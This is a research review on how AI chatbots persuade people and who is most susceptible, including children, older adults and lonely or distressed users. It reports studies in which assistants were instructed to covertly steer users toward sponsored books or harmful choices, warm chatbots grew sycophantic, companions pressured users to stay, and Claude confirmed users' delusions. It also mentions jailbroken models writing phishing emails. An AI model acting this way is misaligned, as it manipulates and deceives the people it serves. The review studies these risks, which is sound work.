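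Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, time pressure made people more likely to adopt a wrong answer from GPT-4o than to replace it with the right one. But most of this difference came from people who rejected its answer and then got the problem wrong themselves. The share who adopted the wrong answer rose only about 4 points, from roughly 76 to 80 percent.

Money and feedback had a larger effect. They reduced how often people followed wrong answers and slightly increased how often they followed right ones, so people became more selective. Still, participants given both solved 45.5 percent of the problems that GPT-4o got wrong, compared with the 64 percent they solved without its help.

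Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which one helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback in three of their experiments with wrong AI advice. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, with advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

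With money at stake, people asked for the AI's advice slightly less often, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 percent in one experiment and from 11 to 16 percent in another. In a third experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, accuracy rose from 7 to 14 percent. In the last two experiments, money did not improve the accuracy of people without AI, who got about 27 percent right either way. The money therefore seems to have made people less willing to accept the AI's answer rather than better at remembering films. But even with money at stake, people with AI did much worse than people without it.

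Automatic advice also made people much less likely to admit that they didn't know an answer. Without money at stake, they declined to answer 35 percent of the questions without AI and 1 percent when the advice appeared on the screen. With money at stake, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. This matters because search engines and writing programs often display AI answers that nobody requested.

Checking may also become harder as people rely on AI more. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they turned to AI even more when they got stuck. One used it for unfamiliar parts of a project, and it changed so much at once that the student couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. These are students' own accounts, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

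Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, more often replaced GPT-4o's wrong answer with the right one. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that such people adopt an AI's answers less often. They may be protected partly because they consult the AI less. In the first experiment, they consulted GPT-4o less often, but once they had consulted it, they were not clearly less likely to follow it. Trust in AI was a stronger predictor than need for cognition.

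### A shopping assistant with sponsors

People choosing a novel have less reason to be on guard than people solving a puzzle, who know they might get it wrong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored."

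Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked with an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. The assistant either showed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, or had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. In one version, the researchers warned people about the promotion and labeled the sponsored books. In another, they told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

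Afterward, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
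| Assistant, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had ignored sponsorship, they would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Talking with an assistant made little difference by itself, but instructing the assistant to persuade people more than doubled the rate. The results did not clearly differ among the five models. Only 22 percent of people in the main persuasion group noticed bias, although those who did could usually identify the sponsored books. Hiding the persuasion lowered the rate by about 20 points because the assistant had to give up some of its more effective techniques.

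The assistant did much of its persuading by neglecting the unsponsored books. It wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it often described the unsponsored ones flatly or added caveats. These two behaviors best predicted what people chose. Salvi and colleagues did not vary them at random, though, so a person who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the assistant to say more about it. The assistant rarely made claims that clearly contradicted the catalog.

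The researchers then offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. After people learned about the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created real conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from titles that matched the person's request, so they were probably about as good as the others. People might regret their choice more if the sponsor were selling an overpriced loan.

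### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can also influence people while they write down what they think. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant that completed sentences in favor of one side made people twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

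Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and others extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* lists the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons among the topics and reports a shift of about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. That equals 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as the AI moved people in the contest with expert human persuaders.

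Most people considered the suggestions reasonable and did not notice that their own opinion had changed. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the AI might be biased and told others afterward that it had been, but Naaman told Scientific American that neither approach helped.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions changed people's opinions more than similar material presented as ready-made arguments. The researchers explain this by noting that people write the biased views themselves, and psychologists have long known that stating a view can lead a person to adopt it. But Particle.news reports that people moved toward the AI's position even if they did not accept its suggestions, so writing the AI's words cannot be the whole explanation. Reading a suggestion may have been enough to make people think of one side's reasons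 before the other's.

### Advice with a hidden aim

People who ask an AI for advice usually assume that it is trying to help them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They gave 233 people three imaginary problems, either about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotions, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be buying a cheap tracker that required a costly subscription, or blaming oneself for the conflict.

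Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten messages with GPT-4o, which had instructions either to help them or to secretly steer them toward a particular harmful option. On the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with the manipulative version and 13 percent with the helpful one. On the financial problems, the figures are 61 and 28 percent in the paper's results section, but 62 and 36 percent in its abstract.

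Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible on financial questions, perhaps because they think of AI as objective about numbers. Their figures only weakly support this conclusion. Even with the helpful version of the AI, people switched to harmful options more often on financial problems than on emotional ones. The hidden aim added 27 to 33 points on financial problems and about 30 on emotional ones.

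In their written comments on the manipulative version, only 13 percent of participants with financial problems and 8 percent of those with emotional ones raised the possibility of ulterior motives. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. A third version, which also had a list of psychological tactics, made participants somewhat more suspicious when the problem was financial but did not lead them to more harmful choices.

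The problems were imaginary, so participants risked no money or friendships and may have thought less carefully than they would about their own lives. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people might have been easier to influence.

### Why neither route fits neatly

The elaboration likelihood model describes how people respond to a message that recommends something. The people in these experiments were choosing a book, writing a paragraph or planning what to do about a friend. They probably did not see the AI's text as an attempt to persuade them, so they had little reason to become skeptical and look for objections. The professional analysts who followed an agent's coin-flip preferences were in a similar position.

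They may still have been thinking. A reader may carefully compare five book descriptions to decide which book he would enjoy, which looks like the central route, without asking why one description is three times as long as the others. A description's length and enthusiasm could also work as cues. The theory allows for either possibility, and these experiments can't distinguish between them because they did not measure people's thoughts.

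A lack of suspicion is probably not the whole explanation either, because telling people about the influence did little to reduce it. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments. In the bookshop, the warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true reduction could therefore be as large as about 12 points, but more than half of the people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers recruited the group with labels a few weeks after the group without them.

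A warning may fail to help because it doesn't supply what the AI left out. A shopper who knows that a book is sponsored still doesn't know what a fair assistant would have said about the other four. Salvi and colleagues suggest another reason, that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the assistant's arguments. Researchers could compare these explanations by showing some shoppers equally detailed descriptions of every book after the conversation. If missing information is the problem, the descriptions should help more than a label does.

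### Distraction, fatigue, voice and long conversations

Distraction is the classic way to reduce people's ability to weigh arguments, as in the 1976 experiment with X's on a screen. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to be distracted while an AI tried to persuade them. The closest is *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), in which some people had a complicated exchange with a chatbot before making a decision. They reported much more mental effort, but their tendency to stick with an existing option barely changed. The tendency was slightly stronger in a budget decision and did not appear in an investment decision, with or without the extra effort. The experiment tested only this bias, not how people respond to arguments, so it provides little evidence on whether distracted people are easier to persuade.

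No one has directly tested fatigue either. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people working on emotional problems switched to harmful options somewhat more often as they went through the three problems, although this could easily be chance (*p* = .06). But in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people became better at resisting Claude's wrong answers over ten questions. People get more tired as a task goes on but also learn more about the AI, and neither study separated these two effects.

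Most persuasion experiments with recent models have used text. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) compared spoken and written debates with an AI and found that people said more when speaking but also repeated themselves more. The comparison did not cover whether they changed their minds. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by voice or text every day for 28 days, but the outcome it measured was whether they came to prefer emotional support from AI.

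Voice could make AI less persuasive, since much of its advantage over expert debaters came from writing long messages quickly. Its typical 294-word message would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. But listeners can't reread an argument, which makes its weak points harder to notice.

The effect of conversation length is also unclear. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people choose when to stop, and they averaged seven rounds of messages. People who continue may be interested, or they may be arguing because they disagree, so comparing long conversations with short ones would not isolate the effect of length. In the later contest with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it would be hard to get people to talk that long without paying them.

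Friendly conversation before the persuasion starts may also make users easier to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people discussed eating habits in a conversation where a second AI agent played another person being persuaded. When that agent gave in, people changed their own attitudes more if the conversation had begun with an icebreaker. Users of a commercial chatbot may have had months of friendly conversation with it before it recommends anything. The Talk2AI project comes closest to this, with four weekly sessions, but its models weren't given a side to argue for. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to assign some people to two rounds of persuasion and others to twenty, and present the same facts to both groups.

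## Are children, older people, and lonely or distressed users more at risk?

Chatbot users include children and people who are lonely, ill or in crisis, but few of them take part in persuasion experiments. Calling such a group "at risk" can mean that the same message changes its members' minds more than other people's, that they encounter more persuasive messages, or that they suffer more when a message changes their minds.

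The group most susceptible to persuasion may not be the one persuaded most often or harmed most. In a hypothetical example, a teenager encounters ten scams a year and falls for 2 percent of them, while a retired person encounters two and falls for 5 percent. The retired person is more susceptible, but the teenager falls for twice as many scams (0.2 a year compared with 0.1). If each successful scam costs the teenager $50 and the retired person $5,000, the retired person loses 50 times as much on average ($500 a year compared with $10).

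The table shows what kind of evidence exists for each group.

| Group | Does the same message move them more? | Are they exposed more? | Are they harmed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | No direct test | Many teenagers use AI companions | Individual cases |
| Older adults | Conflicting results for scam emails | Less use of AI for companionship | More dependence in one trial |
| Lonely or attached users | No direct test | More loneliness among companion users | Correlations with dependence |
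| Distressed or delusional users | No direct test | More replies that could distort beliefs | Correlations and individual cases |

### How much exposure matters

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The voters used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some voters' assistants followed secret instructions to argue against their user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other voters kept the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

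The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One reason for the gap is that 40 percent of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. If the hidden persuasion affected only the people who encountered it, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), about a sixth as much as the open conversation. The rest of the gap probably arose because the assistant mentioned basic income only in passing, in an average of two or three conversations per person.

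Someone who is easy to persuade in an experiment may therefore be in little danger if the AI she uses rarely argues for anything. A user who confides in a chatbot for hours each day may be in more danger, even if she is no easier to persuade, because it has many more chances to influence her.

### Children and teenagers

The evidence on teenagers is mainly about their exposure to conversational AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that as many as 70 percent of American teenagers use AI for companionship. It also cites lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. These cases are a reason for concern, but they do not show how often such harm occurs or whether it is more common among teenagers than among adults who use the same products.

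No published experiment appears to have given children and adults the same persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and existing theories do not clearly predict which group would be persuaded more. Children know less than adults, so they have fewer facts to counter a weak argument and may rely more on cues such as a confident tone. But in McGuire's model, people must understand an argument to be persuaded by it, so an eight-year-old who cannot follow an argument about taxes could be persuaded by it only if the chatbot put it in simpler words.

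Research on phishing, the use of scam messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, offers a little indirect evidence. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists a 2017 study of 353 children aged 8 to 13 in which the younger ones were more vulnerable. The study predates modern chatbots and did not compare children with adults.

Young adults are easier to recruit for studies. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people with an average age of 23 rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts that a participant had rated above the midpoint, and for strictness about acts rated below it.

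When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Ratings barely changed for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot. But those ratings started near the middle of the scale, and the other changes may have occurred because extreme ratings tend to become milder the second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The experiment had no older participants, so it cannot show that young adults are easier to persuade than anyone else.

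### Older adults and scams

Phishing studies don't consistently support the common assumption that older adults are easier to deceive. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* includes one study in which older people were more susceptible, three in which they were less so, and one that found no difference. In another, older people were most susceptible to appeals to return a favor, and younger people to offers of something scarce. A researcher who tested only one of these tactics could have found either age group more susceptible, depending on the tactic.

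Suspicion alone does not seem to protect people. *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a paper on safe smartphone browsing, summarizes research in which older adults were more suspicious of phishing but also more likely to fall for it. Possible reasons include declining cognitive ability, less sensitivity to signs of deception, and a lack of information about fraud. Distrust did not reliably protect the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues either.

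AI-written scams can be effective. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI-written emails had a click rate of 54 percent, the same as emails written by human experts, while control emails had a click rate of 12 percent. The study had 101 participants and did not specifically sample older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and some clicked. No younger people received the same emails, so the study shows that older people can fall for AI-written scams but not that they do so more often than younger people.

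Clicking on a link is also quite different from changing one's mind during a conversation. The *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could provide better evidence. They focused on what makes an AI persuasive, not on who is easiest to persuade, but their sample of nearly 77,000 British adults should reveal even a small difference between age groups. Gallegos and colleagues' result for older people concerns how they react to an AI label, not whether the same message persuades them more than it persuades younger people.

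Older adults appear to be less exposed to AI companionship. Before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The odds of having done so fell by about 2 percent with each year of age. If that rate is constant, a 60-year-old's odds are a little less than half a 20-year-old's (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

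### Loneliness and dependence

Lonely people seem more likely to use companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a study of students who used GPT-3-based chatbots. Ninety percent of them were lonely, a much higher rate than among comparable students. This is evidence that lonely people are more exposed to these chatbots, but by itself it does not show whether the chatbots made anyone lonelier.

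*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used GPT-4o every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, but did not test whether the chatbot changed people's opinions.

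People who spent more time with GPT-4o each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month-long trial, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone who became lonelier during the month might have talked more as a result. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how people would have fared without one. After the first week, most participants were barely dependent, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

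People who had used companion chatbots before ended the trial more dependent on GPT-4o, as did people who trusted it more. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have increased trust instead of the reverse.

Older participants also became more dependent, the opposite of what one might guess from the British survey. The two results are compatible, because younger adults may seek companionship from AI more often while older users become more attached. However, Fang and colleagues looked at many traits and describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

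Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions that differed in warmth. The coldest was formal and avoided any suggestion of a relationship, while the warmest expressed emotions and talked about itself as a friend would. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked with one version, assigned at random, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

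Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder, out of 100, when the week's conversations ended. They also increased people's reliance on the chatbot by 2.7 points. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, perhaps because extreme friendliness from a machine put people off.

Over the month, people enjoyed the warmer versions less but grew sadder about parting from them. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

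These results concern the general population. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses vulnerable people more directly. Participants used Replika, a companion chatbot, or played games for three weeks, and the researchers examined whether lonely people and people with mental health problems were more susceptible to the chatbot's social effects. These were effects on users' relationships with other people, not on their opinions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that word games were more habit-forming than the companion in a four-week follow-up. Lasting use of an AI companion is therefore not necessarily a sign of addiction.

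### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

There are plausible reasons to expect that it does. In Chaiken's model, a wish to get along with someone can bias how a person judges arguments, and a user who dreads losing a companion has a strong reason to get along with it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen suggests that an AI could use rapport to persuade people more effectively. But the talk's results on persuasion and attachment come from separate experiments, and Gausen describes scientists' understanding of the causal links as "quite immature".

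In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about half of the participants discussed British policy with a chatbot that argued for a proposal, and they rated their support for it before and after each conversation. Warmer versions of the chatbot increased attachment, but the paper does not report in its main results whether they also changed people's support more.

The reliance score is only a partial substitute because it combines two questions, one about using the AI's information or acting on its advice and one about wishing to talk with it between sessions. The 2.7-point increase could come from either.

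People's beliefs about whether AI can be conscious or have feelings did change. After four weeks with a warmer version, they were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to think it can, but a single session had no clear effect. The warmer versions could suggest this without arguing for it, just by expressing feelings and describing experiences of their own. This result does not show that attached users would be more likely to believe what a chatbot told them about taxes or medicine.

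Warmth also made the model more likely to agree with users. In tests at settings slightly more extreme than those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. A person attached to a warm chatbot might therefore have her beliefs challenged less often.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues also does not settle whether familiarity makes an assistant more persuasive. Participants' trust in their assistant rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and the hidden persuasion that followed had little effect. Participants also had an openly persuasive conversation, but with a separate chatbot in a survey. To test the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to have a familiar assistant and an unfamiliar one make the same case equally openly.

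Some forms of manipulation work without strong attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some received a reply that pressed them to stay, for example by claiming that the companion existed only for them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that such messages made people in a general sample engage for longer, and that five of six major companion apps used them. Finding out whether the messages work better on lonely people would require comparing lonely participants with the rest.

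### Distress and delusion in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto have studied distressed users without experimenting on them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. About 60 percent were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the relevant conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions.

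Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make such effects more likely:

- treating the AI as an authority
- emotional attachment to it
- reliance on it in daily life
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and more than 300,000 of the second.

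Conversations with stronger amplifying factors generally had more potential to mislead users. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to mislead, those with stronger amplifying factors also more often contained signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. Attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority had the strongest links with these signs. Still, severe vulnerability was more than four times as common as severe potential for reality distortion, so more than three-quarters of severely vulnerable users' conversations did not have severe potential for distortion.

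The AI misled people more often by confirming what they already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In one group of conversations, users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the AI told them emphatically that they were right. They offered more supposed evidence, received more confirmation, and built a larger theory over 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

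Unlike participants in most persuasion experiments, the users in these conversations already agreed with the AI. They were probably also thinking a fair amount, because constructing an elaborate theory takes effort. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, this may have been biased elaboration, with the AI supplying support for one side.

In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief, and most still held it when the conversation ended. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with signs of distorted beliefs received more positive ratings than average, so the problem would not have shown up in satisfaction scores.

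Transcripts cannot show how much of this the AI caused. A person with a persecution delusion might have become more convinced even without Claude, and there was no control group to show how often that happens. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could have missed that a user later regretted following the AI's advice or recovered after talking with a doctor.

The link with vulnerability may partly reflect what vulnerable people discuss. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to mislead users, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Someone going through a divorce is more likely to ask about a relationship, and the AI has less information about a spouse's motives than about a programming error. Its answers could therefore contain more mistakes even if distress did not make the person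 easier to influence.

The ratings may also exaggerate the link, because Opus 4.5 judged both a user's vulnerability and the risk of harm from the same transcript, and a long, emotional conversation gives it more evidence of both. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating would count as agreeing with a "severe" one. The reported rates of severe cases are therefore approximate.

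### What case reports can show

Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that linked long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and subsequent harm. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, cites a database of deaths associated with conversational AI from 2023 to 2026 and a press report of a murder-suicide.

If a case report includes a chat record that shows an AI confirming a delusion just before the user acted on it, that is good evidence that the AI failed to help and some evidence that it contributed to the harm. But long conversations may be a symptom of illness as well as a cause, because a person who is becoming ill may spend whole nights asking a chatbot about their fears.

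Researchers can learn little about the added risk from the number of cases alone. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If one in 10,000 of them developed delusions in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be about 80,000 people, some of whom would talk with the chatbot about their delusions. To estimate the risk from AI, researchers would have to compare people who are similar except in how they use it. Known cases may also be far fewer than actual cases, since families and doctors do not always see the conversations.

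### Why experiments on these groups are scarce

Researchers cannot ethically assign people in crisis to an AI that tries to deceive them. Even studies of healthy adults take precautions. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, gave them a button to end any conversation and report harm, and provided an explanation and resources at the end. Health exclusions, such as those used by Sabour and colleagues, protect people but also leave out those whose susceptibility is least understood. Studying children poses a further problem because they may not understand an explanation afterward well enough to discard what the AI said.

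The groups of greatest concern are also small. If one participant in 20 is severely lonely, an experiment with 1,000 participants would include only about 50 severely lonely people, split between the AI conversation and the control group. The margin of error on the effect for them would be about 4.5 times the margin for the whole sample (√20 ≈ 4.5).

Researchers could run a safe and large enough experiment by measuring participants' loneliness before trying to persuade them about something harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. With as many participants as the *Science* experiments had, the study would include about 3,850 severely lonely people. Researchers could then test whether the same arguments change their views more than other people's. However, someone who is easy to persuade about exercise may still resist advice to leave a spouse or stop taking a medicine.

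## How well can anyone predict who will be persuaded?

A company that wants to protect its most susceptible users, or a scammer who wants to target them, has to identify them in advance. Traits such as trust in AI and need for cognition help only if they account for a large part of the differences in susceptibility between people. Researchers first have to measure those differences, because much of what looks like susceptibility is noise.

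### Why before-and-after changes mislead

Nobody can measure how much a chatbot persuaded one particular person, because nobody can know how that person would have answered without the conversation. If Ana's support for a policy rises by 30 points after she talks with a chatbot and Ben's does not change, Ana is not necessarily easier to persuade. People's ratings also shift when nobody is persuading them, because they misread a question, place a slider carelessly or think of a different example the second time. In Talk2AI, the Italian project with weekly AI conversations, a typical participant's slider answers moved by about 10 points from one week to the next.

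A control group shows how much ratings vary without the chatbot. In an invented example, changes in the control group average 0 points with a standard deviation of 15, and changes in the chatbot group average 10 points with a standard deviation of 17. If the chatbot's effect on each person is unrelated to the background variation, the variances of the two add, so the standard deviation of the true effects is √(17² − 15²) = 8 points. About 95 percent of the changes in the chatbot group would fall between −24 and 44 points, but about 95 percent of the chatbot's true effects would fall between −6 and 26.

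People in this example differ in susceptibility, but by much less than the raw changes suggest. We also can't tell from the calculation whether Ana is one of the more susceptible people. To find out, researchers would have to try to persuade her on several unrelated issues and see whether her views consistently shifted more than other people's.

Comparing groups is easier than measuring individuals, but small differences between groups take large samples to detect. Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. An experiment with about 200 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. If half of the sample moves 5 points further than the other, the experiment needs about 3,100 people for the same chance of detecting that difference. A 2-point difference takes nearly 20,000.

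### Persuasion in parallel

Some political scientists think the differences between groups are mostly too small to matter. Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, they move in its direction by roughly similar amounts. They still disagree afterward because they started far apart.

Coppock distinguishes a strong form of this hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to disprove with a large enough experiment. Coppock replies that a difference such as 3 points for Democrats and 5 for Republicans rarely matters politically. The weak form is that information does not cause backlash, which would mean pushing one group toward a view and another away from it. The hypothesis does not cover messages about which groups support a policy. Learning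 that Republicans in Congress favor a bill, for example, usually makes Republicans like it more and Democrats like it less.

In one of the experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul supporting a flat tax, or read nothing. The table shows how much the article changed support for the tax on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
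| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Every group moved toward the senator's position, even though Coppock thought the article lacked strong evidence. But among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ten days later, the Republicans had kept 80 percent of the effect and the Democrats 58 percent, so the remaining effect was nearly three times as large among Republicans. Coppock calls such differences mild, but they might matter to a campaign deciding whom to contact. The article identified its author as a Republican, which may explain part of the gap.

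Experiments with AI also fit the claim that people move in the same direction better than the claim that they move by similar amounts. People who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important still moved toward GPT-4 Turbo's position, but only about a third as far as the average participant.

The hypothesis also concerns groups, not individuals. In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock wrote that "everyone" responds in the same direction and by about the same amount, but the 2021 draft refers to people from different groups. The change matters because persuasion could be perfectly parallel across parties even if half of the population were impossible to persuade. For example, if half of the people in each party moved 10 points and the other half did not move at all, both parties would average 5 points.

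### Fifty-nine experiments on advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) is the largest test of whether small average effects conceal big differences. It reports 59 experiments on television advertisements, conducted with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, the advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied between experiments no more than chance alone would produce, and they did not clearly differ among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

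The researchers point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large success, one large failure and two other failures. Theorists could then have invented reasons why those advertisements worked or backfired. Research on AI faces the same danger, because a paper about who is most susceptible is more interesting than one that finds no difference.

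However, the experiments rule out only large absolute differences. Democrats moved an estimated 0.035 points more than Republicans, but the margin of error was about 0.07, larger than the average effect. One party could have been twice as responsive as the other without the researchers detecting it. Conversations with AI have much larger effects, so a twofold difference between groups should be easier to detect.

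### What an explained variance of 0.34 means

Coppock's hypothesis seems to conflict with the Talk2AI paper's claim that language models persuade only susceptible people. Carrillo and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict reported opinion change, and it explained 34% of the variance (R² = 0.34).

The 34 percent figure means that the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in people's answers, measured in squared points. In ordinary points, the gain is smaller. Guessing the average answer for everyone would typically have been off by about 31 points on the 100-point slider, while the model was typically off by 25. The figure is neither the share of people who are persuadable nor the share of the change that the AI caused.

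The figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose features partly by how well those features predicted these same participants' answers. Each participant also had four conversations. If the researchers trained the model on some of a person's conversations and tested it on others, the model could have learned to recognize that person from their combination of age, household size and personality scores.

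A more conventional analysis of the same data gives a lower figure, with measured traits and features of the conversations explaining 17 percent of the variation in reported opinion change. When the analysis also gave each person their own baseline, the figure rose to 55 percent. So people differed from one another in ways that persisted from week to week, and the questionnaires mostly failed to capture those differences. Some people may have been easier to persuade, and others may just have tended to set the sliders near the top.

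Talk2AI is compatible with Coppock's work because Coppock compared a message's effects across groups, while Talk2AI predicted what individuals reported. Neither measured how much the effect of persuasion varies between individuals.

It may be easier to predict persuasion from circumstances than from traits. Hölbling and colleagues found that results varied widely across their seven studies, and suggest this was partly due to the subject and the degree of interaction. Seven studies are too few to establish this, but the model and its instructions also mattered in the much larger *Science* experiments.

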